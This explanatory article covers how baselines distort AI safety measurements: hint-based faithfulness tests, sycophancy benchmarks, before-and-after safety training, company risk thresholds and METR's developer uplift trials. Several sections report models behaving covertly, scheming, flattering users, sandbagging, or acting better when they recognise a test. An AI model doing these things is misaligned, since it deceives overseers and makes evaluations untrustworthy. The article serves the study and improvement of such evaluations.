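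Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because written reasoning compresses a computation spread across the whole network and can't include everything that mattered. To test this, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how likely a model was to mention the hint at least once in several attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or formatting, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

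Incompleteness therefore explains some of the omissions, mainly for one model and one type of hint. Even in those cases, someone monitoring a model usually reads one response, not 16, and would often miss the hint's influence.

The researchers also found that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. In many settings, replacing such reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases. They warn that if developers train models to do well on hint tests, the models may learn to mention hints without disclosing other influences any more often. The score would then rise because of the developer's training, without deliberate deception by the model.

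### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Evaluators test for it by asking a question with and without a user's opinion, or by objecting to the model's answer. They measure how often the model's answer moves towards the user's view.

This comparison misses flattery that doesn't depend on a stated opinion. If a model praises every essay, its praise will be the same whether or not the user claims to have written it, so the difference is zero. A human baseline can reveal this kind of flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of personal advice that found AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

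The two conditions must also differ only in what the evaluators want to test. A recent audit of the SycEval benchmark describes a comparison that fails this requirement. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with those made after. On maths questions, it found sycophancy in 61.75% of cases with early objections and 56.52% with late ones, and attributed the gap to timing. But the objections also differ in content. An early objection has to name an answer, since the model hasn't given one yet, whereas SycEval's milder late objections only tell the model that it is wrong.

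Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

- Naming an answer in the late objection made the model follow the user 45.7 points more often.
- When both objections named an answer, the early one made the model follow the user 14.3 points *less* often than the late one.
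- SycEval's original comparison mixes the two effects and gives a rise of 31.4 points (45.7 − 14.3), so early objections appear to cause more sycophancy.

The effect of timing reversed in this way in three of the five combinations of model and question format that Gupta and colleagues tested. This doesn't prove that SycEval's published result would also reverse, because the models were different and only the two milder of SycEval's four levels of objection have the flaw.

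They found a second problem in an instruction that tells the model how to format its answer. When they moved it from the objection to the original question, one model gave in 19 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, so its position may not explain the whole difference. In both cases the baseline changed because of how the evaluators wrote their prompts, not because of anything the models or their developers did.

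A model's default answer also varies between attempts. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is sure doesn't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. Gupta and colleagues therefore generated 20 responses to each prompt. A test that looks only at the most likely response would report 0% sycophancy for a model that gives in 20% of the time, because that model's most likely response is to keep its answer.

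Newer tests rely less on the default answer. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) has the user state an opinion and, in a separate conversation, the opposite opinion. A model that agrees 90% of the time that cats are better than dogs may give that answer regardless of the user's opinion. If it also agrees 90% of the time that dogs are better than cats, it is agreeing with whatever the user says. The paper classifies a model's behaviour on a topic as sycophantic if it agrees more than 60% of the time with both sides, and as opinionated if the two rates differ by more than 40 points.

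This works best for matters of taste. On factual questions, a model should change its answer if the user is right. SycEval therefore separates changes towards the correct answer from changes away from it, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* labels each of the user's claims as valid or not, so that justified agreement doesn't count as sycophancy.

### Before and after safety training

Developers also compare a model before and after safety training. They keep the earlier version unchanged as a reference model, so the newly trained model can't alter the baseline. But the training may change how the model reacts to tests as well as how it otherwise behaves.

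OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, that is, not to secretly pursue goals of their own. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. OpenAI and Apollo then edited the models' reasoning to find out whether this awareness affected their behaviour. Covert behaviour increased when they suppressed reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they inserted it. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models recognising that they were in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish how much covert behaviour would fall in real use, which the experiment did not measure.

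Measured covert behaviour could fall sharply just because a model recognises more tests after training. Suppose a model acts covertly on 20% of tasks it believes are real and 2% of tasks it recognises as tests. Before training, it recognises 10% of tests, so evaluators measure a covert behaviour rate of 18.2% (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2). After training, it recognises 90% of tests, and the measured rate falls by 79%, to 3.8% (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2). The model's behaviour in each situation is unchanged, and if it rarely suspects a test in real use, it still acts covertly on about 20% of tasks there.

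Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap between tests and real use directly:

ED = P_T − P_D

Here P_T is how often the behaviour occurs in test-like conditions, P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like real use, and ED is the evaluation differential. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer accepts up to 10% in real use, so the model appears safe. If other evidence suggests ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use would be 25%, which is above the developer's limit.

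A single average over tests and real use can't show whether a model behaves differently in the two. With equal numbers of each, a model that always does something in tests and never in real use has the same average as a model that does it half the time in both.

### Why percentage reductions mislead

Even when a model doesn't react to the test, a percentage reduction can make safety training look better or worse than it is. If the rate of bad behaviour falls from 20% to 2%, the reduction is 90%. If it falls from 4% to 2%, the reduction is 50%. After training, both models behave badly equally often, about 20,000 times per million tasks. A third model that went from 0.4% to 0.2% would also show a 50% reduction, but it would behave badly only about 2,000 times per million.

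Provocative prompts can also inflate the starting rate, as in the earlier safety filter example. If the second model's starting rate were 20% instead of 4%, it would also show a 90% reduction.

Percentage reductions are useful because safety tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so their rates may be much higher than those in real use. If training reduces the behaviour by the same proportion everywhere, the percentage reduction in the test also applies to real use, but the final rate does not. That assumption fails for the model that learned to recognise tests, because its measured rate fell by 79% while its behaviour in real use hardly changed.

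Reporting the rates both before and after avoids some of the confusion. On MASK, for example, activation steering reduced the share of answers that didn't count as honest by 59%, from 46.4% to 18.8%, which is still almost one answer in five.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Some models behave better when told they are being tested. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful requests disguised as role-play, with and without a description of the safety evaluation. The description raised the share of safe responses from 3% to 78% for Mistral Large and from 55% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3, but had no effect on the small Qwen2.5-3B. Because the description included the evaluation's topic and possible consequences, the models may have been responding partly to a hint about what the evaluators wanted.

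A much shorter notice had a similar effect in *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. In an experiment about donations, this greatly reduced bias in almost all the models.

It's less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test by themselves. Knecht and colleagues found weak effects, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's awareness of tests affected its safety behaviour in different directions, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model could change its behaviour without acting strategically, because it may have learned from its training data that people behave more carefully when someone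 is assessing them.

Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by comparing transcripts where the model mentions being tested with the rest. But models often recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, even though the models' internal activations distinguished tests from real use. For individual prompts, the correlation between this internal signal and what the model wrote was below 0.19. The transcripts without a mention will therefore include many where the model recognised the test, so the comparison will understate the difference in behaviour.

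The comparison fails completely if a model treats every situation as a test, because there is then no unaware group. Evaluators could make their prompts more realistic, but the model would still assume it was being tested and behave the same way. They would find no difference between the two conditions, just as they would for a model that behaves well whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

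The original test may still be useful. If the model also suspects a test in real use, it should behave there as it did in the evaluation. In the game-theoretic model by Kovařík and colleagues, an AI that can't distinguish testing from deployment has to act the same way in both. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) argues that suspicion caused by the tasks themselves should arise in both settings if the tasks are the same. But the model might later find convincing evidence that a situation is real. Its good behaviour could then stop, and the earlier comparison would not have shown that this could happen.

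Souly and colleagues tried to make their tests hard to distinguish from real use. They built a simulation of a coding assistant and compared its transcripts with records of the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On ordinary tasks, the best model identified the simulated transcript only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models could still recognise the scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned in 17.1% of cases that it might be in a test when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught.

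Developers can also check whether models suspect a test more often in evaluations than in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. A model that suspects a test everywhere could also produce similar rates, so developers have to consider how high both rates are as well as the difference between them.

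For some dangerous behaviour, there may be no real use to compare test results with. Souly and colleagues note that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model has good reason to suspect a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that evaluators who can't construct a defensible version of real use classify the evaluation differential as undetermined and not treat the test result as a claim about deployment. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour within a test can't show whether a model's dependence on test cues is strategic or a failure to generalise, because both look the same there.

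## Which baselines do company risk thresholds use?

Large AI developers publish safety policies that set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards before releasing a model or, in some cases, developing it further. Many misuse thresholds depend on how much a model helps people cause harm, compared with a baseline. A model has little direct control over these baselines, but developers define them, and new releases from any company can change some of them.

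Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best models of 2023, and 40% with the models already on the market. If a new model raises the share to 45%, it adds 35 percentage points compared with 2021, 30 compared with 2023, and only 5 compared with today.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI systems and "post-AI" if it includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A pre-AI baseline with a stated date is fixed, and a post-AI baseline is rolling.

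### What the thresholds compare with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people without frontier AI could not cause it on the same scale or at the same cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, repeats the 2021 baseline for novices.

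OpenAI may replace this version of the Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached Critical. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), from November, describes new requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

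Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a dated baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, a model crosses this threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023", so the baseline includes whatever help those models gave. For known weapons, Anthropic asks only whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and gives no baseline date.

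Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets risk thresholds for weapons, hacking and manipulation. A model reaches one of these thresholds if its help could result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which a footnote defines as "relative to a baseline without generative AI". Google gives no date for the baseline, so it could be today's world without generative AI, which nobody can observe, or the world before generative AI existed.

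Evaluators would have to estimate such a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this by breaking an attack into steps and estimating the risk of each step when attackers don't use language models. The estimates are based mainly on how often similar events happened in the past, and experts then correct them. As AI use spreads, records from before it describe current attackers less well. The method differs for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI, because these have no baseline without AI.

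No model can change which tools existed in 2021, so a dated baseline is not endogenous in the way a default score is. A developer can still estimate it wrongly or rewrite it. OpenAI's "net new" rule and Anthropic's footnote both give the year only as an example, and Anthropic revised its whole threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking has no date. It depends on whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks", which change as AI tools spread.

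Some companies' risk thresholds count other AI models as part of the baseline. Williams and colleagues quote three examples from policies published in February 2025. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that no model meets the threshold if an attacker could use another one instead, however dangerous both are. Microsoft considers how much a model helps beyond the tools and information currently available, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. Amazon considers whether a model provides help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models.

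| Company | Baseline for misuse | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for biology and chemistry | Fixed |
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons | Fixed |
| Google | A world without generative AI | Pre-AI, with no date |
| Meta | The world without this particular model | Rolling |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weights models | Rolling |
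| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | No date, so probably rolling |

### How competitors affect safeguards

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to decide which safeguards are enough. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider other companies' models when they make this decision, even where the threshold itself has a fixed or pre-AI baseline.

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's rules let it "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

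OpenAI's policy uses two baselines. A model that greatly helps novices compared with 2021 counts as High even if similar models are available, but OpenAI can then reduce the safeguards it requires.

Google likewise considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also recommend weaker security for a model's weights if comparable public models have weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google's score for its definition of tolerable risk because version 3.0 of its framework allowed comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. Version 3.1 lists other public models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards against misuse, but not among those for models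 that could speed up AI research.

Anthropic's rules have changed more. Williams and colleagues recount that its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

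Anthropic's current policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own, but Appendix A lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour would lead it to take on additional commitments. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

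- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it "will meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". It will delay its own models until it can.
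- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A competitor can therefore end the first commitment by catching up, even though this makes Anthropic's model no safer. If that competitor has weak safeguards, the second commitment does not apply either. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in situations that the appendix does not cover.

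OpenAI's rules for biology and Google's rules for misuse therefore fit the pattern of a fixed or pre-AI baseline for the threshold and a rolling baseline for safeguards. Anthropic's rules fit it only partly, because strong competitors can raise what the company requires of itself, just as weak ones can lower it. Meta's and Microsoft's rules do not fit it, because both companies consider alternatives when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stricter treatment.

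### The case for counting models already available

If a freely downloadable model already gives attackers everything they need, another company adds little safety by guarding the same knowledge, and its safeguards cost money and may put it at a disadvantage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, thresholds should usually measure how much AI increases the risk instead of the total risk. Biosecurity has a precedent for considering what others already do, since one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already work with it. However, Williams and colleagues note that governments regulate such laboratories much more strictly than AI developers.

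Anthropic's stronger argument is that holding back alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

This is a better argument for continuing to build models than for removing their safeguards, because a developer could stay at the frontier and still keep inexpensive safeguards that its competitors lack. It also assumes that the competitors' risk is unavoidable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their competitors' *expected* models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will.

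### What a company would have to verify

Williams and colleagues explain that before a company lowers its safeguards on these grounds, it has to verify three things:

1. The other model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. The other model does not have equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A company may find it difficult to establish what a competitor's model can do. It may have only public reports, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate the results. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it raises its own baseline. Even a company's own model can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

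Safeguards are even harder for outsiders to see. Companies may keep them secret, and a model's behaviour does not reveal everything its developer did before release. Different techniques can also give equal protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge other companies' safeguards reliably.

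Even if a company gets both of these judgments right, total risk can still rise. Suppose 100 people want to build a weapon, and 10% of those who use an unguarded model would succeed. A second company has an equally capable model with safeguards that nobody can get around. If all 100 people use the unguarded model, 10 succeed, whether or not the second company removes its safeguards. But if 30 of them have never heard of the unguarded model and only try the guarded one, 7 people succeed with the safeguards in place and 10 without them. Removing the safeguards then increases the number of successful attackers by 43%, even though the two models are equally capable.

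The argument for lowering safeguards assumes that attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the last assumption unlikely to hold, because attackers may be able to do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using either alone.

The argument is even weaker for harm that no attacker intends. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the total harm depends on how many people use it, so a second unsafe model exposes more people. The risk of losing control may also add up across models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. The risk could be higher if escaped models worked together.

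Courts may also reject the argument that one more contributor makes no difference. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, a court would still hold every owner liable.

Williams and colleagues worry that the least responsible company ends up setting the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this but does not prevent it. If the other developer's protections rated 3 out of 10, for example, OpenAI could lower its own to 4. Williams and colleagues base these objections on how the clauses could work, not on documented cases of companies using them to weaken their safeguards.

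### How a company's own releases raise its baseline

A baseline of "what is already available" can include the company's own released models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted in 2024 that it was often unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own systems or only its competitors'. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", and Google's main example is a "non-Google" model, so neither company can directly use its last release to justify its next one. Meta's wording has no such limit. If Meta had already released a model that could enable a catastrophe, a second model with the same ability would not be necessary for that catastrophe to happen.

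A company can also help raise its own baseline through a competitor, even if both compare their models only with those of other companies. Suppose company A releases a model, and company B cites it to justify releasing a similar one with slightly weaker safeguards. A can then cite B's model to justify weaker safeguards on its next release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the lowest risk tier for weapons if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines. If people publish what they learned from an earlier model, that knowledge becomes part of the baseline for later models.

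With a rolling baseline, small increases in risk can add up even though every model passes, and they add up faster if each is a percentage of the previous model's risk. If a company accepts increases of up to 5% over the previous release and every release adds 4%, the risk after n releases is 1.04ⁿ times the starting risk.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
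|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 4% |
| 2nd | 4% | 8% |
| 6th | 4% | 27% |
| 12th | 4% | 60% |

All twelve releases pass, though the last is 60% riskier than the starting point.

The result also depends on how often the company releases models. These twelve releases each pass if they come out monthly, but if the company makes the same progress and releases a model every three months, each release adds 12.5% and fails. More frequent releases therefore make the test easier to pass without making any model safer. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever.

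These figures are invented, and no developer can measure the risk of catastrophe to within 4%. This imprecision makes the problem worse, because developers can easily miss an increase smaller than the measurement error at each release. Like percentage reductions in safety tests, these percentages also don't show how large the risk is, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms.

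Risk can also accumulate across an industry when several companies each add a little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), citing Alaga and Chen, calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

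Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. In the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report.

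These reports could show a gradual increase in risk if Anthropic measures it consistently across reports. But the policy sets no numerical limit on total risk. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, so it could report a rising total and still decide to continue.

### When a new version needs full testing

Developers update models too often to run every dangerous-capability test each time, so they need a rule, with its own baseline, for when a new version has changed enough to require full testing.

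Google normally runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks for meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance "relative to the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment". A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Google therefore measures change from the last version it fully assessed, even if it has released others since.

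Suppose each version is 4% more capable than the one before, and a 10% increase triggers full testing. If Google compares each version with the previous one, the increase is always 4%, so no version gets a full test. If Google compares each version with the last fully tested one, the increase is 4%, then 8%, then 12.5%, so every third version gets a full test. Over twelve versions, Google would run four full tests, and no untested version would be more than about 8% ahead of the last tested one.

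In general, if c is a model's measured capability, k the new version, a the last version fully tested and s the increase that triggers a test, the rule is to test when

c(k) − c(a) ≥ s

The left side is the sum of every change since version a, so small changes add up. If the developer measured from the previous version instead of version a, it would discard the earlier changes at every update.

Google's reference point moves forward after each full test, but it only determines when to test. The full assessment judges the model against thresholds based on a world without generative AI, so the problem of the twelve releases does not return. If the assessment instead compared the model with the last tested version and accepted increases of up to 15%, the model would pass all four tests and still end up 60% more capable.

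The rule works only if Google notices the changes. Its check uses general benchmarks and features such as the model's size, which may miss a new dangerous skill. A benchmark on which a model already scores close to 100% can't show much further improvement, and a model that sandbags on it would also appear to have changed less. Even when Google finds a material increase, it runs a full assessment only if it believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. Google makes that judgment itself, and the framework gives no number for it.

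Google also has alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may update the threshold. This can avoid false alarms, but each time Google raises the threshold, it leaves less room for error.

Anthropic also has a rule to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than *all* the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. A series of small improvements will eventually meet this condition, unless Anthropic counts a brief comparison with the previous model as an analysis. In that case, the baseline would move forward with every release. Anthropic's Risk Reports provide a second check because they are due every three to six months, however little the models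 seem to have changed.

An earlier Anthropic policy, from October 2024, used more measurable triggers. It called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements following a model's initial training. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and more efficient methods. Two successive doublings would together trigger an assessment, even though neither would on its own.

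OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release externally, and to smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It doesn't specify whether it measures these increases from the last model it tested or the last one it released. If it measures from the last release, a series of small updates could add up to a large increase without any of them appearing significant.

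## What happens to uplift studies when the control group depends on AI?

In a randomised uplift study, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to a group that may use AI or a control group that may not. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, the AI probably caused the difference. The control group's result is the baseline, an estimate of how the AI group would have done without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

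A model can't lower this baseline by sandbagging, because the controls don't use the model. But as AI spreads, researchers find it harder to recruit people who are willing to work without it and to ensure that they do. The resulting shifts are passive, because they come from people changing their habits and not from a model acting strategically.

### METR's first developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial by the evaluation organisation METR with 16 software developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they usually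 recorded their screens while working.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The trial measured the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the researchers adjusted for the AI group's tasks being slightly harder by chance, judging by the developers' own predictions. In a study of this size, random assignment can still leave the baseline tasks somewhat easier or harder than the AI group's.

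Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. If METR had relied on the developers' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, it would have reported a speedup instead of a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues suspected that developers who depend heavily on AI might have stayed away from the trial. Nobody mentioned this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another such study because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI.

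### Developers who won't work without AI

This became a serious problem in METR's next study, which began in August 2025. It had the same basic design but was larger, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
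| Later study, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later study, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but it calls the new data an unreliable signal and only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

METR's main concern about its developer study is selection. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among participants METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR believes that the missing tasks are a minority of the total.

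METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but the pay cut, rather than the spread of AI, probably explains some of the selection.

The developers missing from the study are the most optimistic about AI, and the missing tasks are those on which developers expect AI to help most. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect.

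To see how large this bias could be, suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30.

- If they submit every task, the study finds the true saving of 25%, because (70 × 10 + 30 × 60) / 100 = 25.
- If they withhold 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the study finds about 16%, because (70 × 10 + 10 × 60) / 80 = 16.25.

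Randomisation can't correct this, because developers withhold the tasks before the coin flip. The study correctly measures the saving on the 80 tasks they submit, but it can't measure anything about the 20 they withhold.

The bias can also grow as AI improves. Suppose a better model saves 80% of the time on those 30 tasks, and developers now refuse to do any of them without AI. The true saving rises to 31%, but the study's estimate is only 10%. Someone who compared the two studies would conclude that AI had become less useful. METR expects this selection effect to get worse as models improve.

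Selection can also happen after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers in the later study were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose each group has three tasks that would take 1, 2 and 6 hours without AI, and AI halves the time for each. The averages are 3 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it. If developers abandon the 6-hour task in the control group, its average also falls to 1.5 hours, and the saving seems to disappear. Adjusting for predicted difficulty, as Becker and colleagues did, would remove much of this error, except where a task turns out harder than the developer expected. In the first trial, developers left similar numbers of tasks unfinished in the two groups, 7 in the control group and 6 in the AI group.

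METR's argument for a lower bound is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial is a reason for some caution, since its participants thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. Even so, they could have been right about which tasks it helped with most.

Other problems could push the estimate up. Some developers said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. If they produced worse code with AI, part of the time saved would not be a real gain. Time also became harder to measure, because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited.

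It's also unclear what counts as time saved on a task that nobody would do without AI. If AI cuts a 20-hour task to 2 hours, it nominally saves 18 hours. But if the developer would otherwise have skipped the task because it wasn't worth 20 hours, the benefit is smaller than 18 hours of work. Some developers told METR that they now choose different kinds of tasks to suit what AI agents do well.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asks about speed and value separately, and respondents don't have to give up AI to take part. METR calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. The flaw is mainly that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The baseline in such a survey is what respondents imagine their work would be like without AI. The developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points, believing they were 20% faster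 when they were 19% slower.

### Controls who use AI anyway

Even people who agree to work without AI may use it. This is called contamination, and in a simple case its effect is easy to calculate.

Let T be the success rate of the group with AI, and C the rate that controls would reach if none of them used it. The true uplift is T − C. Now suppose that a share q of the controls do as well as the AI group because they used AI. The control group's average rises to (1 − q)C + qT, so the study finds

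measured uplift = T − [(1 − q)C + qT] = (1 − q)(T − C)

or, more simply,

measured uplift = (1 − q) × true uplift.

If 40% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it, the true uplift is 20 percentage points. But if a quarter of the controls break the rules by using AI and do as well as the AI group, 25% of all controls succeed and the measured uplift is 15 points. A model that would otherwise fail a 16-point safety limit could therefore pass.

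The share q can differ from the share of controls who use AI. If 20% of them use it and get half of the usual benefit, q is 10%. But q can also be higher than the share of users. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that language models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. A control who simply copies a model's answers might therefore outperform the average person in the AI group.

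Researchers who know q, the share of the control group that used AI against the rules, can divide the measured uplift by 1 − q to recover the true value. This also widens the confidence interval, which doubles in width at q = 50%. At q = 100%, the groups perform equally well and the true uplift can't be recovered. Researchers rarely know q precisely, because participants who broke the rules have a reason to hide it.

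As long as q is below 100%, contamination makes an effect look smaller but doesn't reverse it. A study that finds a large uplift is therefore still good evidence of one, but a study that finds little or none has to show that its controls worked without AI.

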